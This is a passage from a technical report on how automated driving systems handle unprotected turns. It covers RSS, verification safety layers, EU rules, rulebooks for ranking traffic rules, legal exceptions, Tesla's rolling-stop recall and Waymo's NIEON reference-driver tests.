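The zero is expected, because the simulator uses much the same model as the proof. That model contains only two relevant vehicles, and both keep to their lanes. The oncoming driver starts braking 0.3 s after the ADS enters the area where their paths cross. A driver who took 1.5 s to start braking would travel 16 m further at 13.4 m/s before doing so. The study also covers only an emergency stop, not the decision to accelerate out of the junction.

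A vehicle described as using RSS may not apply the RSS rules for junctions. Haydon and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the autopilot of CARLA, a driving simulator, behaved dangerously at a junction despite a safeguard from an RSS software library. They explain that the safeguard essentially applied the rule for following another car. An assessor should therefore ask which RSS rules the software contains and test them at a junction.

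### A vehicle that causes no crash if others obey the law

RSS uses common-sense assumptions about how other people behave, and Maierhofer and colleagues object that its rules have no legal basis. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) starts from traffic law instead. It defines "legal safety" to mean that an autonomous vehicle never causes an accident, no matter what other road users do within the traffic rules.

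Their method adds a safety layer to whatever software plans the vehicle's path. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe how such a layer works:

1. The planning software proposes a path.
2. The safety layer calculates every place that each nearby road user could legally reach over the next few seconds.
3. It finds the last moment on the proposed path at which the vehicle could still escape all of those places.
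4. From that moment, it plans a fallback path that ends in a safe state, such as standing still in a suitable place.
5. The vehicle follows the proposed path only if the layer finds such a fallback. Otherwise, it carries out the last fallback that passed the check.

The vehicle therefore doesn't need to predict what an oncoming driver will do, as long as it has a safe response to anything the driver might lawfully do. During the turn, it may creep forward as long as it can still stop safely before the oncoming lane. Before the vehicle enters that lane, the layer must find either a safe way across or a safe place to stop.

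Pek and Althoff tested the layer on a BMW with planning software designed to steer and accelerate at random, and the layer still prevented collisions. This helps assurance because engineers can replace the planning software, even with a machine-learning model, without proving the new version safe from scratch. The result still depends on the sensors detecting obstacles as soon as they come into range.

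Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that others follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. The criticism is fair, but other drivers may not obey the law either. The layer can adjust its prediction for a driver who is already misbehaving, which helps with a car that the sensors measure at 20 m/s. It can't help if a driver first breaks a rule after the ADS has committed to the turn. Pek and Althoff count it as an advantage that the vehicle's operator could then show that someone else broke the law. This would help to settle liability but wouldn't prevent the crash.

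### Assumptions and the numbers behind them

Both methods need bounds on other people's behaviour. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, gives developers a minimum set of assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behaviour to consider in such models. For a set of common scenarios, it identifies the quantities that need a bound, such as another vehicle's speed, acceleration, braking and response time. It does not prescribe the values, so two developers can follow the standard and require very different gaps.

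The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives some values for how fully automated vehicles turn and cross in dry conditions where no more specific traffic rule applies. When a vehicle turns across oncoming traffic, traffic with priority should not have to slow down. If dense traffic justifies it, the vehicle may make others slow, but their time to collision must never fall below a threshold based on the oncoming vehicle's speed, a reaction time of 1.5 s and braking of at most 3 m/s². A separate threshold protects traffic approaching on the road the vehicle is joining. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) replaced the diagram for these rules but left the values unchanged.

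The inputs suggest that the threshold gives an oncoming driver just enough time to stop. A car at 13.4 m/s needs 50 m to stop, which it would cover in 3.7 s at that speed, so the threshold would be 3.7 s. It is unclear whether "never falls below" applies only when the ADS commits to the turn or until it has cleared the lane. In the second case, the oncoming car must still be 3.7 s away when the ADS finishes its 3.7 s turn, so it must be about 100 m away when the turn starts.

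The table compares the distances from the crossing area at which each method would allow the turn.

| Method | Distance at 13.4 m/s | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to clear plus 1.5 s | 70 m | 105 m |
| RSS, with 1.5 s response and 4 m/s² braking | 56 m | 98 m |
| EU dense-traffic rule, applied when the ADS commits | 50 m | 97 m |
| EU dense-traffic rule, applied until the ADS clears | 100 m | 171 m |

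The last reading makes little sense as an exception for dense traffic, because it requires more room than a turn that doesn't make anyone slow down. Even so, a developer should agree with the approval authority which reading applies before testing, since the choice can double the required distance. Developers may also use other values if they document them, show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, and support the values with data from vehicles in service.

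The regulation allows for a vehicle being unable to stop for a hidden pedestrian or cyclist, but requires it to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. In the blocked-view example, the ADS slows from 13.4 to 8.9 m/s, a reduction of only 16 km/h, so it fails. If it approaches at 12.3 m/s, it passes but still hits the person at about 6.7 m/s. It avoids the collision only if it slows to 10.7 m/s on the approach. Meeting the legal minimum therefore doesn't show that the approach speed was safe.

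### Whether a cautious vehicle can still move

Critics of worst-case calculation say that a vehicle that allows for everything will never find a gap in dense traffic. A standard formula from traffic theory makes it possible to test this. If oncoming cars arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, the average wait for a gap of T seconds is:

```
average wait = (e^(λT) − 1)/λ − T
```

The table applies this formula to one oncoming lane without traffic lights.

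| Gap required | 600 cars an hour | 1,200 cars an hour | 1,800 cars an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 s | 1 s | 4 s | 7 s |
| 5.2 s | 3 s | 9 s | 20 s |
| 7.5 s | 7 s | 26 s | 76 s |
| 10 s | 16 s | 71 s | 285 s |

Requiring a longer gap adds little waiting time in light traffic, but in heavy traffic, going from 5.2 s to 10 s raises the average wait from 20 seconds to nearly five minutes. The objection therefore holds for extreme assumptions, but a gap of around five seconds is workable on most roads. Real traffic often arrives in bunches with longer gaps between them, which shortens the wait. At a signalled junction, the oncoming traffic also stops when its light turns red, though an ADS that regularly waits for this will delay the drivers behind it.

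Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept the objection. If b_max were infinite, every vehicle would have to treat the one ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally, so they want regulators to choose reasonable values. They also reject the idea that a careful driver must never affect anyone else, because a vehicle that changed lanes only when nobody had to adjust would block traffic in most societies. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later RSS paper, likewise argues that the model has to allow agile driving. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as requiring drivers to avoid aggressive driving while permitting assertive driving, and notes that the line between the two depends on what a society accepts. Local habits differ, and the median gap that turning drivers accepted in Changchun was well below the 5.2 s calculated here.

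Allowing assertive driving shortens waits, but it relies partly on the oncoming driver to avoid a crash. If an oncoming car is 50 m away and travelling at 13.4 m/s, it arrives at almost the same moment as the ADS clears the lane. If the ADS hesitates, the oncoming driver has to brake.

Simulations give some support to the claim that formal checks need not be overcautious. In Haydon and colleagues' simulations, the condition rejected 62 of the 2,358 starting combinations that never led to a collision, or about 3%. The Technical University of Munich (2020) quotes Althoff as saying that the safety layer did not reduce driving performance in simulations.

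The best evidence comes from real traffic. Pek and Althoff recorded a human driver on four trips along a 17 km route near Munich in afternoon commuter traffic, then checked afterwards whether their safety layer would have intervened. On the trip with the most interventions, 6,056 of 6,157 checks (98.36%) passed. They reviewed the other 101 by hand and judged 47 of the interventions justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by 30%.

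However, the human driver had priority on most of the route, so the study provides little evidence about waiting to turn across traffic. Of the 54 unjustified interventions, 33 happened because the software did not yet include priority rules and so predicted that other vehicles might turn in front of the car. This kind of error would be most common at junctions. The 98.36% figure also gives equal weight to every moment of driving, including long stretches of following the road.

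The developer could test the objection better by recording, for each attempted turn, how long the ADS waited, which gaps it refused, and which assumption led to each refusal. If most refusals came from allowing for oncoming cars at 20 m/s on a road where almost nobody drives that fast, the developer could argue for assuming a lower maximum speed. The developer would need to support that argument with local speed data and explain what happens when someone does drive at 20 m/s.

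## Deciding when one rule gives way to another

An ADS can judge every gap correctly and still have no lawful way forward. It may be first in the queue at a red light when an ambulance comes up behind, and be able to make room only by crossing the stop line. A vehicle may have stalled beside a solid centre line, so that passing it means driving on the wrong side of the road. Or the ADS may be waiting to turn in the middle of a junction when the road it is turning into becomes blocked and crossing traffic is about to get a green light.

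Someone has to decide which rule the ADS may break and by how much, usually long before the vehicle reaches the junction.

### Exceptions in the law, and necessity

Some of these conflicts disappear on a closer reading of the law. The Highway Code lets British drivers cross a solid white centre line to pass a stationary vehicle if this is necessary and the road is clear. The conflict at a red light is harder to resolve. The Code tells drivers to let emergency vehicles pass while complying with all traffic signs, so crossing the stop line for an ambulance is an offence in Britain. *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Manas and Paschke, 2023) treats giving way to an ambulance on an emergency call as a permitted reason to cross the line under German law.

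Where the law has no exception, a human driver may plead necessity, the defence that breaking a rule prevented a greater harm. In *R v Martin* (1989), the English Court of Appeal confined this defence to people acting reasonably and proportionately to avoid a threat of death or serious injury. In *Buckoke v Greater London Council* (1971), Lord Denning imagined a fire engine at a red light, with the road clear and a man trapped in a burning house 200 yards ahead. He thought a driver who went through the light would commit an offence but should be congratulated. Emergency vehicles have since gained an exemption, but it does not cover cars that go through a red light to make way for them.

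The defence of necessity fits an automated driving system poorly because a human driver has seconds to choose, while a developer chooses months ahead, for a whole fleet, and has time to ask for a change in the law. The defence also does not help at a blocked junction where nobody is in danger.

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reports attempts to encode necessity so that a vehicle can choose the lesser violation when no lawful action exists. But the vehicle may have caused the conflict itself. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a vehicle that obeys the rules within its planning horizon while overtaking a long truck, but then nears a traffic sign with no room to finish overtaking or pull back in. For the same reason, an exception for blocked junctions should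 not cover an ADS that could have seen the blockage before it entered.

### Ranking the rules

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, described a general method that they used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules that may be only partly ranked. Each rule assigns every possible outcome a score, with zero for full compliance and higher scores for worse violations.

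The way violations of a rule are scored determines how the vehicle breaks that rule when it has to. If all speeding scores 1, an ADS that must exceed the limit doesn't get a better score for exceeding it only slightly. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the ADS keeps braking even when it can't avoid the impact.

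One rule may rank above another, two may rank equally, or their order may be left open. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of an open pair. Path x is at least as good as path y under this condition:

```
for every rule on which x scores worse than y,
   x scores better than y on some higher-ranked rule
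```

Suppose an ADS is partway through an unprotected turn when a van stalls in the road it is entering. The van's driver gets out and stands beside it. The opposite lane is empty and in full view, but it lies across a solid line, and local law has no exception for stalled vehicles. The ADS has three paths, with these invented scores:

| Path | Person: metres short of a 1.5 m clearance | Line: metres driven over the line | Blockage: seconds spent in the junction |
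|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van to move | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0.6 | 0 | 5 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 12 | 6 |

The person rule ranks above the blockage rule and the line rule, which aren't ranked against each other. Squeezing past is ruled out because it scores worse on the person rule than waiting or crossing the line. Those two options score equally on the person rule, but waiting does better on the line rule and crossing does better on the blockage rule, so the rulebook doesn't determine which one the ADS should take. The ADS would cross if the blockage rule ranked above the line rule, and wait if the order were reversed.

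Censi and colleagues consider such gaps useful because they let developers decide details that the specification doesn't need to settle, but in this example developers would be deciding whether the vehicle should break the law.

Another option is to rank the two lower rules equally and add their violation scores. If each second of blockage counts as 1 and each metre over the line counts as w, waiting scores 60 and crossing scores 6 + 12w. The ADS chooses the lower total, so it crosses if w is below 4.5.

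Adding the three scores together would be more dangerous. If a metre of missing clearance counted as 10 and the other units as 1 each, squeezing past would score 11, crossing 18 and waiting 60, so the ADS would drive within 0.9 m of the person. The ranking prevents this, but its weakness is that the smallest difference on the top rule outweighs everything below it. If crossing left the ADS one centimetre short of the required clearance, it would wait, even if it was holding up an ambulance.

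The choice of path depends on the scores as well as the ranking. If the required clearance were 0.8 m instead of 1.5 m, squeezing past would score zero on the person rule and beat both other paths. If a regulator fixes the order of the rules but lets each company define the scores, vehicles from different companies can still behave differently in the same situation.

One of Censi and colleagues' experiments shows that the ranking of rules can change which vehicle is hit and at what speed. They fed nuTonomy's planning software false data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, too close for it to stop from 9.5 m/s within its braking limit. When all collisions counted equally, the software swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault ranked above avoiding those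 caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed. The second ranking reduces the company's liability but makes the crash harder, so an assessor should ask the company to justify it.

Rankings can also change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026) suggests that an ambulance on duty may rank progress above keeping to its side of the road, and that rules about making intentions clear should rank higher at busy junctions. Each change of ranking needs its own tests, including tests of what happens when the ADS misjudges the situation and applies the wrong ranking.

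### Writing the exception into the rule

Manas and Paschke put the exception inside the formula instead. In words, their red-light rule is:

```
always ((ego is at the intersection and the light is red)
   implies ((the stop line is in front of ego and ego is stopped)
            or (a priority vehicle is behind ego
                and ego crosses the stop line)))
```

A vehicle that uses an exception written into a rule has complied with that rule. In a rulebook that ranks its rules, the same manoeuvre is a violation that the ADS chose because the alternatives were worse. It is easier for a lawyer to compare a written exception with the statute than to compare a ranking with it.

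The formula still needs work, because it permits the car to make way for an emergency vehicle but does not require it to. Manas and Paschke tested the formula on a simulated scene in which the car crosses the line to let an emergency vehicle through. They then changed the scene so that the car stays put and the emergency vehicle hits it, and they classed this as a violation. But a car stopped just behind the line satisfies the first branch of the formula, whatever is behind the car.

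The second branch does not require the crossing road to be clear, and it sets no limit on how far past the line the car may go. It may also be too strict about distance. Manas and Paschke define "in front" as within 1 metre in the same lane and say that "behind" can be defined similarly. Under that definition, a car that makes room while the ambulance is still 10 metres back breaks the rule. A safer version would require a siren or flashing lights (which they left out for brevity) and a clear crossing area. It would also let the car go only as far as it needs to.

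Their monitor took about 2.7 seconds per rule, which they think may be too slow for live use. They also assumed that the vehicle detects exceptional situations correctly, which matters more once a rule has an exception. With this exception, an ADS that mistakes a recovery truck's beacon for an ambulance's could cross a red light, when otherwise it would only stop needlessly.

Written exceptions cover only the situations that somebody foresaw. A rulebook's ranking can compare paths in any situation that its rules can score, but the highest-ranked path may break a rule in a way that no legislator has considered. A developer could use written exceptions for common conflicts and a ranking for the rest. Frequent use of the ranking in one kind of situation would then be a sign that the law needs another exception.

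### What the Law Commissions asked and recommended

In a consultation that began in 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked when automated vehicles should be allowed, or required, to depart from road rules. For example, they asked if it could ever be right for a vehicle to drive onto the pavement, speed or "edge through" pedestrians, according to Highways Magazine's *Driverless car consultation sparks debate*.

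| Proposed exception | Replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mount the pavement for an emergency vehicle | 124 | 56% in favour |
| Mount the pavement to avoid a collision | 124 | 52% in favour |
| Exceed the speed limit within accepted tolerances | 123 | About evenly split |
| Edge through pedestrians | 125 | About 60 strongly against, about 30 in favour |

Respondents were self-selected, so the percentages don't measure public opinion. The answers also depended on who was asked. In a poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 80% of respondents (28 people) said that automated vehicles should never mount the pavement. The motoring organisation RAC polled 2,201 motorists, and 85% would allow speeding in the interests of safety.

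Supporters of letting automated vehicles mount the pavement mostly argued that the vehicles should have the same options as human drivers. Some wanted strict limits, and the Confederation of Passenger Transport suggested a maximum speed of about 5 km/h. Transport Systems Catapult, a British innovation centre, opposed swerving onto the pavement to avoid a crash. It argued that swerving would very rarely be the best response on a 30 mph road, and that sensors might miss people coming out of buildings.

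Opponents of allowing speeding said that the accepted tolerances exist because of inaccurate equipment and enforcement priorities, and do not permit speeding. Supporters gave the example of accelerating past a lorry to avoid a broken-down vehicle ahead.

Edging forward matters in an unprotected turn because pedestrians may keep crossing the exit. Charles Fox, who studies encounters between pedestrians and automated vehicles, argued that people will always step in front of a vehicle that poses no threat at all, so it will never make progress. Others found the idea shocking, particularly for people who can't see the vehicle or move away quickly. Apollo Vehicle Safety, another respondent, distinguished creeping forward to encourage people to give way from deliberately allowing contact. Creeping forward might be acceptable at a junction exit, provided the ADS can stop before it touches anyone.

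The final recommendations in the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022) concentrate on how to handle breaches. Before a vehicle counts as self-driving, the authority must be satisfied that it can drive "safely and legally" without anyone monitoring it. If it then does something that would be criminal for a human driver, the regulator and the company responsible for the vehicle resolve the matter between them, with an emphasis on learning from it. The commissions also recommended a forum to collaborate on road rules.

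This arrangement allows for a justified breach without approving it in advance. A vehicle that mounts an empty pavement to let an ambulance pass may have broken the law, but the regulator can take the reason into account. The weakness is that a developer has to program the vehicle before knowing how the regulator will respond, which makes the forum important.

### Tesla's rolling stops

In 2022, American regulators dealt with a company that had written its own exception. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta was a driver-assistance system whose driver had to supervise it. From October 2020, it included a function that let cars pass all-way stop signs without stopping. Tesla's recall report to NHTSA, number 22V-037, gives the conditions. The car rolled through at up to 5.6 mph only if all of these held:

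- The driver had enabled the function in the settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
- It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
- Every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Otherwise, the car was designed to stop fully.

NHTSA met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss the function, and Tesla then agreed to disable it with a software update. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles. Tesla reported that it knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said publicly that there had been no safety issue because the cars slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear. NHTSA held that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash, and that the law on safety defects also covers deliberate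 design choices.

Tesla's argument has some merit. At 5.6 mph, or 2.5 m/s, a car that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 1.8 m, so it could usually avoid a person it had detected. Many human drivers roll through stop signs with less information. But every condition about other road users depends on the car detecting them, and a full stop gives the sensors and the supervising driver more time to detect a cyclist they have missed. At an all-way stop, drivers also use each other's stops to work out who goes first.

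The absence of known crashes is weak evidence unless the number of rolling stops is known. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent rolling stops without a crash would be consistent with a crash rate as high as one in 1,000, and 3 million with a rate as high as one in a million. Supervising drivers may also have prevented some crashes, so even a large number of crash-free rolling stops would not show what the software would do alone. A better test would compare the rates of crashes and near misses for rolling stops and full stops at similar junctions.

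Even good results would not have made the manoeuvre legal, but they could have supported a request for a change in the law like Idaho's in 1982, which let cyclists treat stop signs as give-way signs. Tesla agreed to the recall, so it set no court precedent, but it shows that a regulator can act against a deliberate breach without waiting for a crash.

### How much discretion to allow

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts, 12 of them academics. The experts considered an automated vehicle behind a slow cyclist on a road with double yellow lines. The opposite lane was empty, but there was no safe passing zone in sight. The passenger had an important meeting and would arrive on time if the vehicle kept its current speed. The experts consistently put safety first and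 were flexible about following the rules strictly. Suryana and colleagues conclude that vehicles should be able to depart from the rules in limited, justified ways.

The cyclist case is a weak reason for an exception, because the vehicle can follow the cyclist safely and lawfully, though it may arrive late. An exception is easier to justify when obeying a rule creates danger, such as when a stopped vehicle blocks an ambulance. Rigid driving can also confuse people. Manas, Keser and Knoll point out that a vehicle that never edges forward at a four-way stop may wait forever, because other drivers expect some assertiveness.

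Critics worry about letting companies choose when their vehicles may break a rule. Transport Systems Catapult told the Law Commissions that any speed tolerance would become the new limit as manufacturers competed to make their vehicles attractive. Fox reported informal conversations with a carmaker, known for an assertive image, that was interested in programming its vehicles to match that image. Exceptions also make vehicles harder to predict. Pedestrians who know that cars stop on red can step out with some confidence, but they can't know which companies' vehicles are programmed to continue in some circumstances.

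These objections apply more strongly to exceptions made for speed or convenience than to a narrow exception for ambulances that covers every vehicle and that the public can read.

### Who authorises an exception, and what record it leaves

Only legislators, or officials they have authorised, can make a prohibited manoeuvre lawful. A regulator can decide how to respond to a breach, and a developer can propose exceptions and show that they work. Customers should have no say, although Tesla let them select its exception in the settings menu. London's Metropolitan Police told the Law Commissions that vehicles should always obey the law and leave any decision to depart from it to the person in charge, but a driverless taxi has no such person.

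Censi and colleagues propose a similar division of labour. They argue that national or global regulation should set the main priorities on safety and liability after public discussion, rather than leaving them to engineers. They also prove that a company can add detail to a shared rulebook without reversing any of its existing preferences, as long as the company only ranks rules whose order was open, combines rules of equal rank or adds new rules at the bottom. A regulator could therefore publish a short rulebook and check that each company had made only these kinds of change, but it would also have to fix the scores of the top rules.

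Each use of an exception should leave a record that someone outside the company can check. Transport for West Midlands, a regional transport authority, suggested treating emergency pavement-mounting as a reportable event open to independent investigation. For a red light crossed to let an ambulance through, the record should contain:

- the rule, its version, and the exception or ranking that the ADS relied on
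- the sensor data showing the ambulance and the state of the crossing road
- the other paths that the ADS considered, with their scores
- how far the vehicle went over the line, for how long, and who had to react
- the earliest moment at which the ADS could have avoided the conflict

The last item lets investigators tell a real emergency from poor planning. The ADS's log will contain any mistakes in its perception, so investigators also need the raw sensor data and, where possible, an independent source such as a junction camera. The company should also report how often its vehicles use each exception, because one they use every day is no longer an emergency measure.

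## Testing junction behaviour against a reference driver

Formulas and rankings set out how an ADS should behave at a junction. Engineers test how it actually behaves by staging conflicts, usually in simulation, and counting the collisions. For example, they might have another driver turn across its path. The count alone doesn't show whether the ADS drove well, because some conflicts leave no driver enough time to stop. Engineers therefore repeat the same conflict with a reference driver, a defined model or standard of human driving, in place of the ADS.

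The result depends heavily on whether the ADS is the initiator or the responder. The initiator is the road user whose action creates a conflict, and the responder is the one who must react to it. In an unprotected turn, the ADS is the initiator if it turns in front of an oncoming car that is too close. It is the responder if it is driving straight and someone else turns in front of it. These roles are separate from priority and fault.

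### From a junction conflict to a test result

The first step is to choose the conflicts. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo's engineers combine types of road user, manoeuvre and traffic control, then discard combinations that can't end in a collision or that lie outside the ODD. If the ODD excludes unprotected left turns, for example, they don't need scenarios in which the ADS makes one. They check the remaining list for omissions against crash databases, recordings of human near misses and the company's test drives.

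The engineers then set speeds, distances and sight lines for each conflict. In one of Waymo's scenarios, a scooter rider leaves a crosswalk and suddenly enters the path of the ADS, while a pickup truck parked near the junction blocks the view. Varying every detail would produce far too many tests, so the engineers choose representative combinations. They concentrate on conflicts that the reference driver has some chance of escaping but cannot escape easily, because only these separate a good response from a poor one.

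The simulator runs each scenario with the ADS and with the reference driver, and engineers compare the collisions. They also estimate injury risk, since a collision at 5 mph and one at 40 mph would otherwise count the same. Waymo records a "serious injury event" when the predicted probability of a serious injury is at least 5% in a crash between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

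Finally, engineers have to check the simulator. Before each launch of a driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a test track with the same software. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track. In most runs, the simulated vehicle must also be level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment, so that the ADS does not slow down faster in simulation than in reality. The track tests use soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, because hitting a real car would be dangerous. They are therefore weak evidence that the simulator is accurate when a car turns across the path of the ADS.

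### NIEON, a driver who never looks away

Waymo first compared its software with the people who had been driving in real fatal crashes. Waymo (2022) acknowledged that some of those drivers may have been impaired. Outperforming a drunk driver is a low standard, so the company built a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) describes the model as a consistent, always attentive driver who does not exist in the human population.

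The hardest part of building such a model is setting its response time. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that real traffic conflicts often have no clear moment from which to measure response time. For example, if an oncoming car waiting to turn creeps forward, its driver may be about to turn or may only be getting a better view.

NIEON's clock starts when another road user first does something surprising. Evidence of danger then builds up until the need for evasive action is clear. The interval between these two moments is the ramp-up time, and the model uses it to predict the response:

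```
response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time
```

When a car swings abruptly across the road, the ramp-up time is short, so the reference driver responds quickly. Waymo fitted the relationship between ramp-up time and response time to recordings of human drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. People mark the start and end of the ramp-up by hand, following guidelines, so the result depends partly on their judgement.

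Waymo can make the reference driver react faster or slower by changing the intercept, which is similar to choosing a different percentile of human drivers. It uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, so the ADS has to meet a stricter standard where people are more easily hurt. Kusano and colleagues do not give the value of either intercept.

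Once NIEON responds, its braking increases by 30 m/s² every second, up to a maximum of 8.3 m/s². The simulator runs three responses, braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and keeps the best outcome. This favours the reference driver, since a human has to pick one without knowing how the others would end. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) notes that NIEON brakes much like an earlier Japanese model, and calls NIEON pioneering because it also steers.

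Small differences in response time can determine whether the reference driver has a collision. Suppose a car turns across the reference driver's path 20 m ahead, and the reference driver is travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph). It stops in 19.3 m if its response time is 0.5 s, but hits the car at about 10 m/s if its response time is 1.0 s. Whoever sets the intercept therefore influences how many collisions the ADS may have and still pass.

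The NIEON reference driver starts with the position and speed of the ADS when the conflict begins, so the comparison covers only the emergency response and not the approach to the junction. If the ADS approaches a junction with a blocked view too fast, the reference driver starts at that same speed.

### Thirteen thousand scenarios

Kusano and colleagues report how Waymo used NIEON before starting driverless services in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The engineers ran more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% with a pedestrian or cyclist and 52% with another vehicle, and sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, the ADS had to do at least as well as NIEON in each group, on both collisions and serious injury events, so good results with cars could not make up for poor results with cyclists.

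The ADS passed, but Kusano and colleagues do not report how many collisions it or NIEON had, so readers can't tell by what margin. The result is also not a crash rate, because the scenarios are not weighted by how often they happen on the road.

Waymo checked its scenario library against test drives by reviewing 419 simulated collisions. Each followed a moment when a test driver had taken over, and in each the ADS was the responder. Although the library was built from crash data and years of testing, it did not cover 106 of the collisions (25%). In 46 of those 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unusual way. Waymo added scenarios to fill these gaps.

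In the same paper, the reference driver changed along with the ADS in one group of pedestrian scenarios. A new software version braked earlier and harder than the old one, which had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. The new version had more simulated collisions but still met the standard. Its new behaviour also changed the time at which NIEON began to take evasive action. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and kept it. That may have been right, but a fixed reference would have made the two versions easier to compare.

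### The fatal crashes in Chandler

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) shows how much of the benefit comes from not causing conflicts and how much from escaping those that others cause. Of the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, an outside engineering firm reconstructed the 91 with usable records. The researchers excluded motorcycles, heavy vehicles and roads with limits above 45 mph, among other cases, which left 72 crashes. They then ran 91 simulations, each replacing one driver with Waymo's software.

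| Role of the ADS | Simulations | Avoided by ordinary driving | Avoided by an emergency manoeuvre | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

An emergency manoeuvre here means braking harder than half the acceleration of gravity, or turning the vehicle faster than 8.3 degrees per second. Ordinary driving avoided 72 of the 91 collisions (79%), and emergency manoeuvres avoided another 12 (13%). In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the ADS from behind.

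The perfect initiator score is limited evidence of safe junction behaviour. Waymo (2021) credits it to obeying the rules, yielding and choosing proper gaps. At junctions, the original initiators had either run a red light or crossed without a protected signal phase. Software that reliably stops at red lights will avoid the first kind of crash almost by definition. The second kind is a better test because the ADS had to choose a gap, but the simulations left out most other traffic, so queued vehicles rarely blocked its view of oncoming cars. Testing on human crashes also can't reveal mistakes that only software makes. The researchers recognise this limit and rely on other methods to find such mistakes.

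The responder results are more informative about junctions. In this role, the ADS avoided 17 of 21 junction collisions, including all six in which another vehicle drove straight across its path. In each of the four it failed to avoid, a vehicle made an unprotected left turn in front of it. The ADS avoided only four of the seven collisions in which it was going straight and the turning vehicle came from the opposite direction. It reduced the impact speed in all four collisions it failed to avoid, from 43 to 35 mph in the least successful case and from 39 to 13 mph in the most successful.

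In 2022, Scanlon and colleagues tested the NIEON reference driver in the 16 responder conflicts that had required an emergency manoeuvre. They started NIEON at Waymo's approach speed in each conflict.

| | Waymo's ADS | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided, of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Avoided at junctions, of 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Avoided elsewhere, of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

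A difference of two collisions could easily be chance. In two cases only one driver crashed, and if the drivers were equally good, both cases would favour Waymo one time in four. The injury results are stronger, because Waymo's software had the lower injury risk in all six cases where either driver crashed. It achieved this mainly by responding earlier. In three of the six, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

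All six cases involved an unprotected left turn by someone else. In one of them, NIEON's crash was more dangerous than the original, despite its full attention, because it was travelling slightly faster. The human driver had been just below the speed limit, while NIEON took its speed from the ADS, which was exactly at the limit.

Both Chandler studies relied on one reconstruction of each crash, based mostly on police material. Scanlon and colleagues warn that some of the junction collisions were avoided only narrowly, so a slightly different speed or position might have changed the outcome. The software is also several years old. Scanlon and colleagues (2026) republished the NIEON comparison through SAE International, an engineering association, but the figures date from 2022 and do not describe a newer system.

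### A modelled driver in Santa Monica

Waymo used a reference driver to defend its robotaxi's performance in a collision in Santa Monica, though the collision was not at a junction. The robotaxi braked from 17 to 6 mph before hitting a child who had run out from behind a tall SUV. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), Waymo said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so the difference matters if the model is right.

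A careful driver might have approached more slowly than the robotaxi did, since NHTSA reported other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. If Waymo's model works as NIEON does in the published studies, the model started at the robotaxi's speed of 17 mph, so it could not have slowed earlier.

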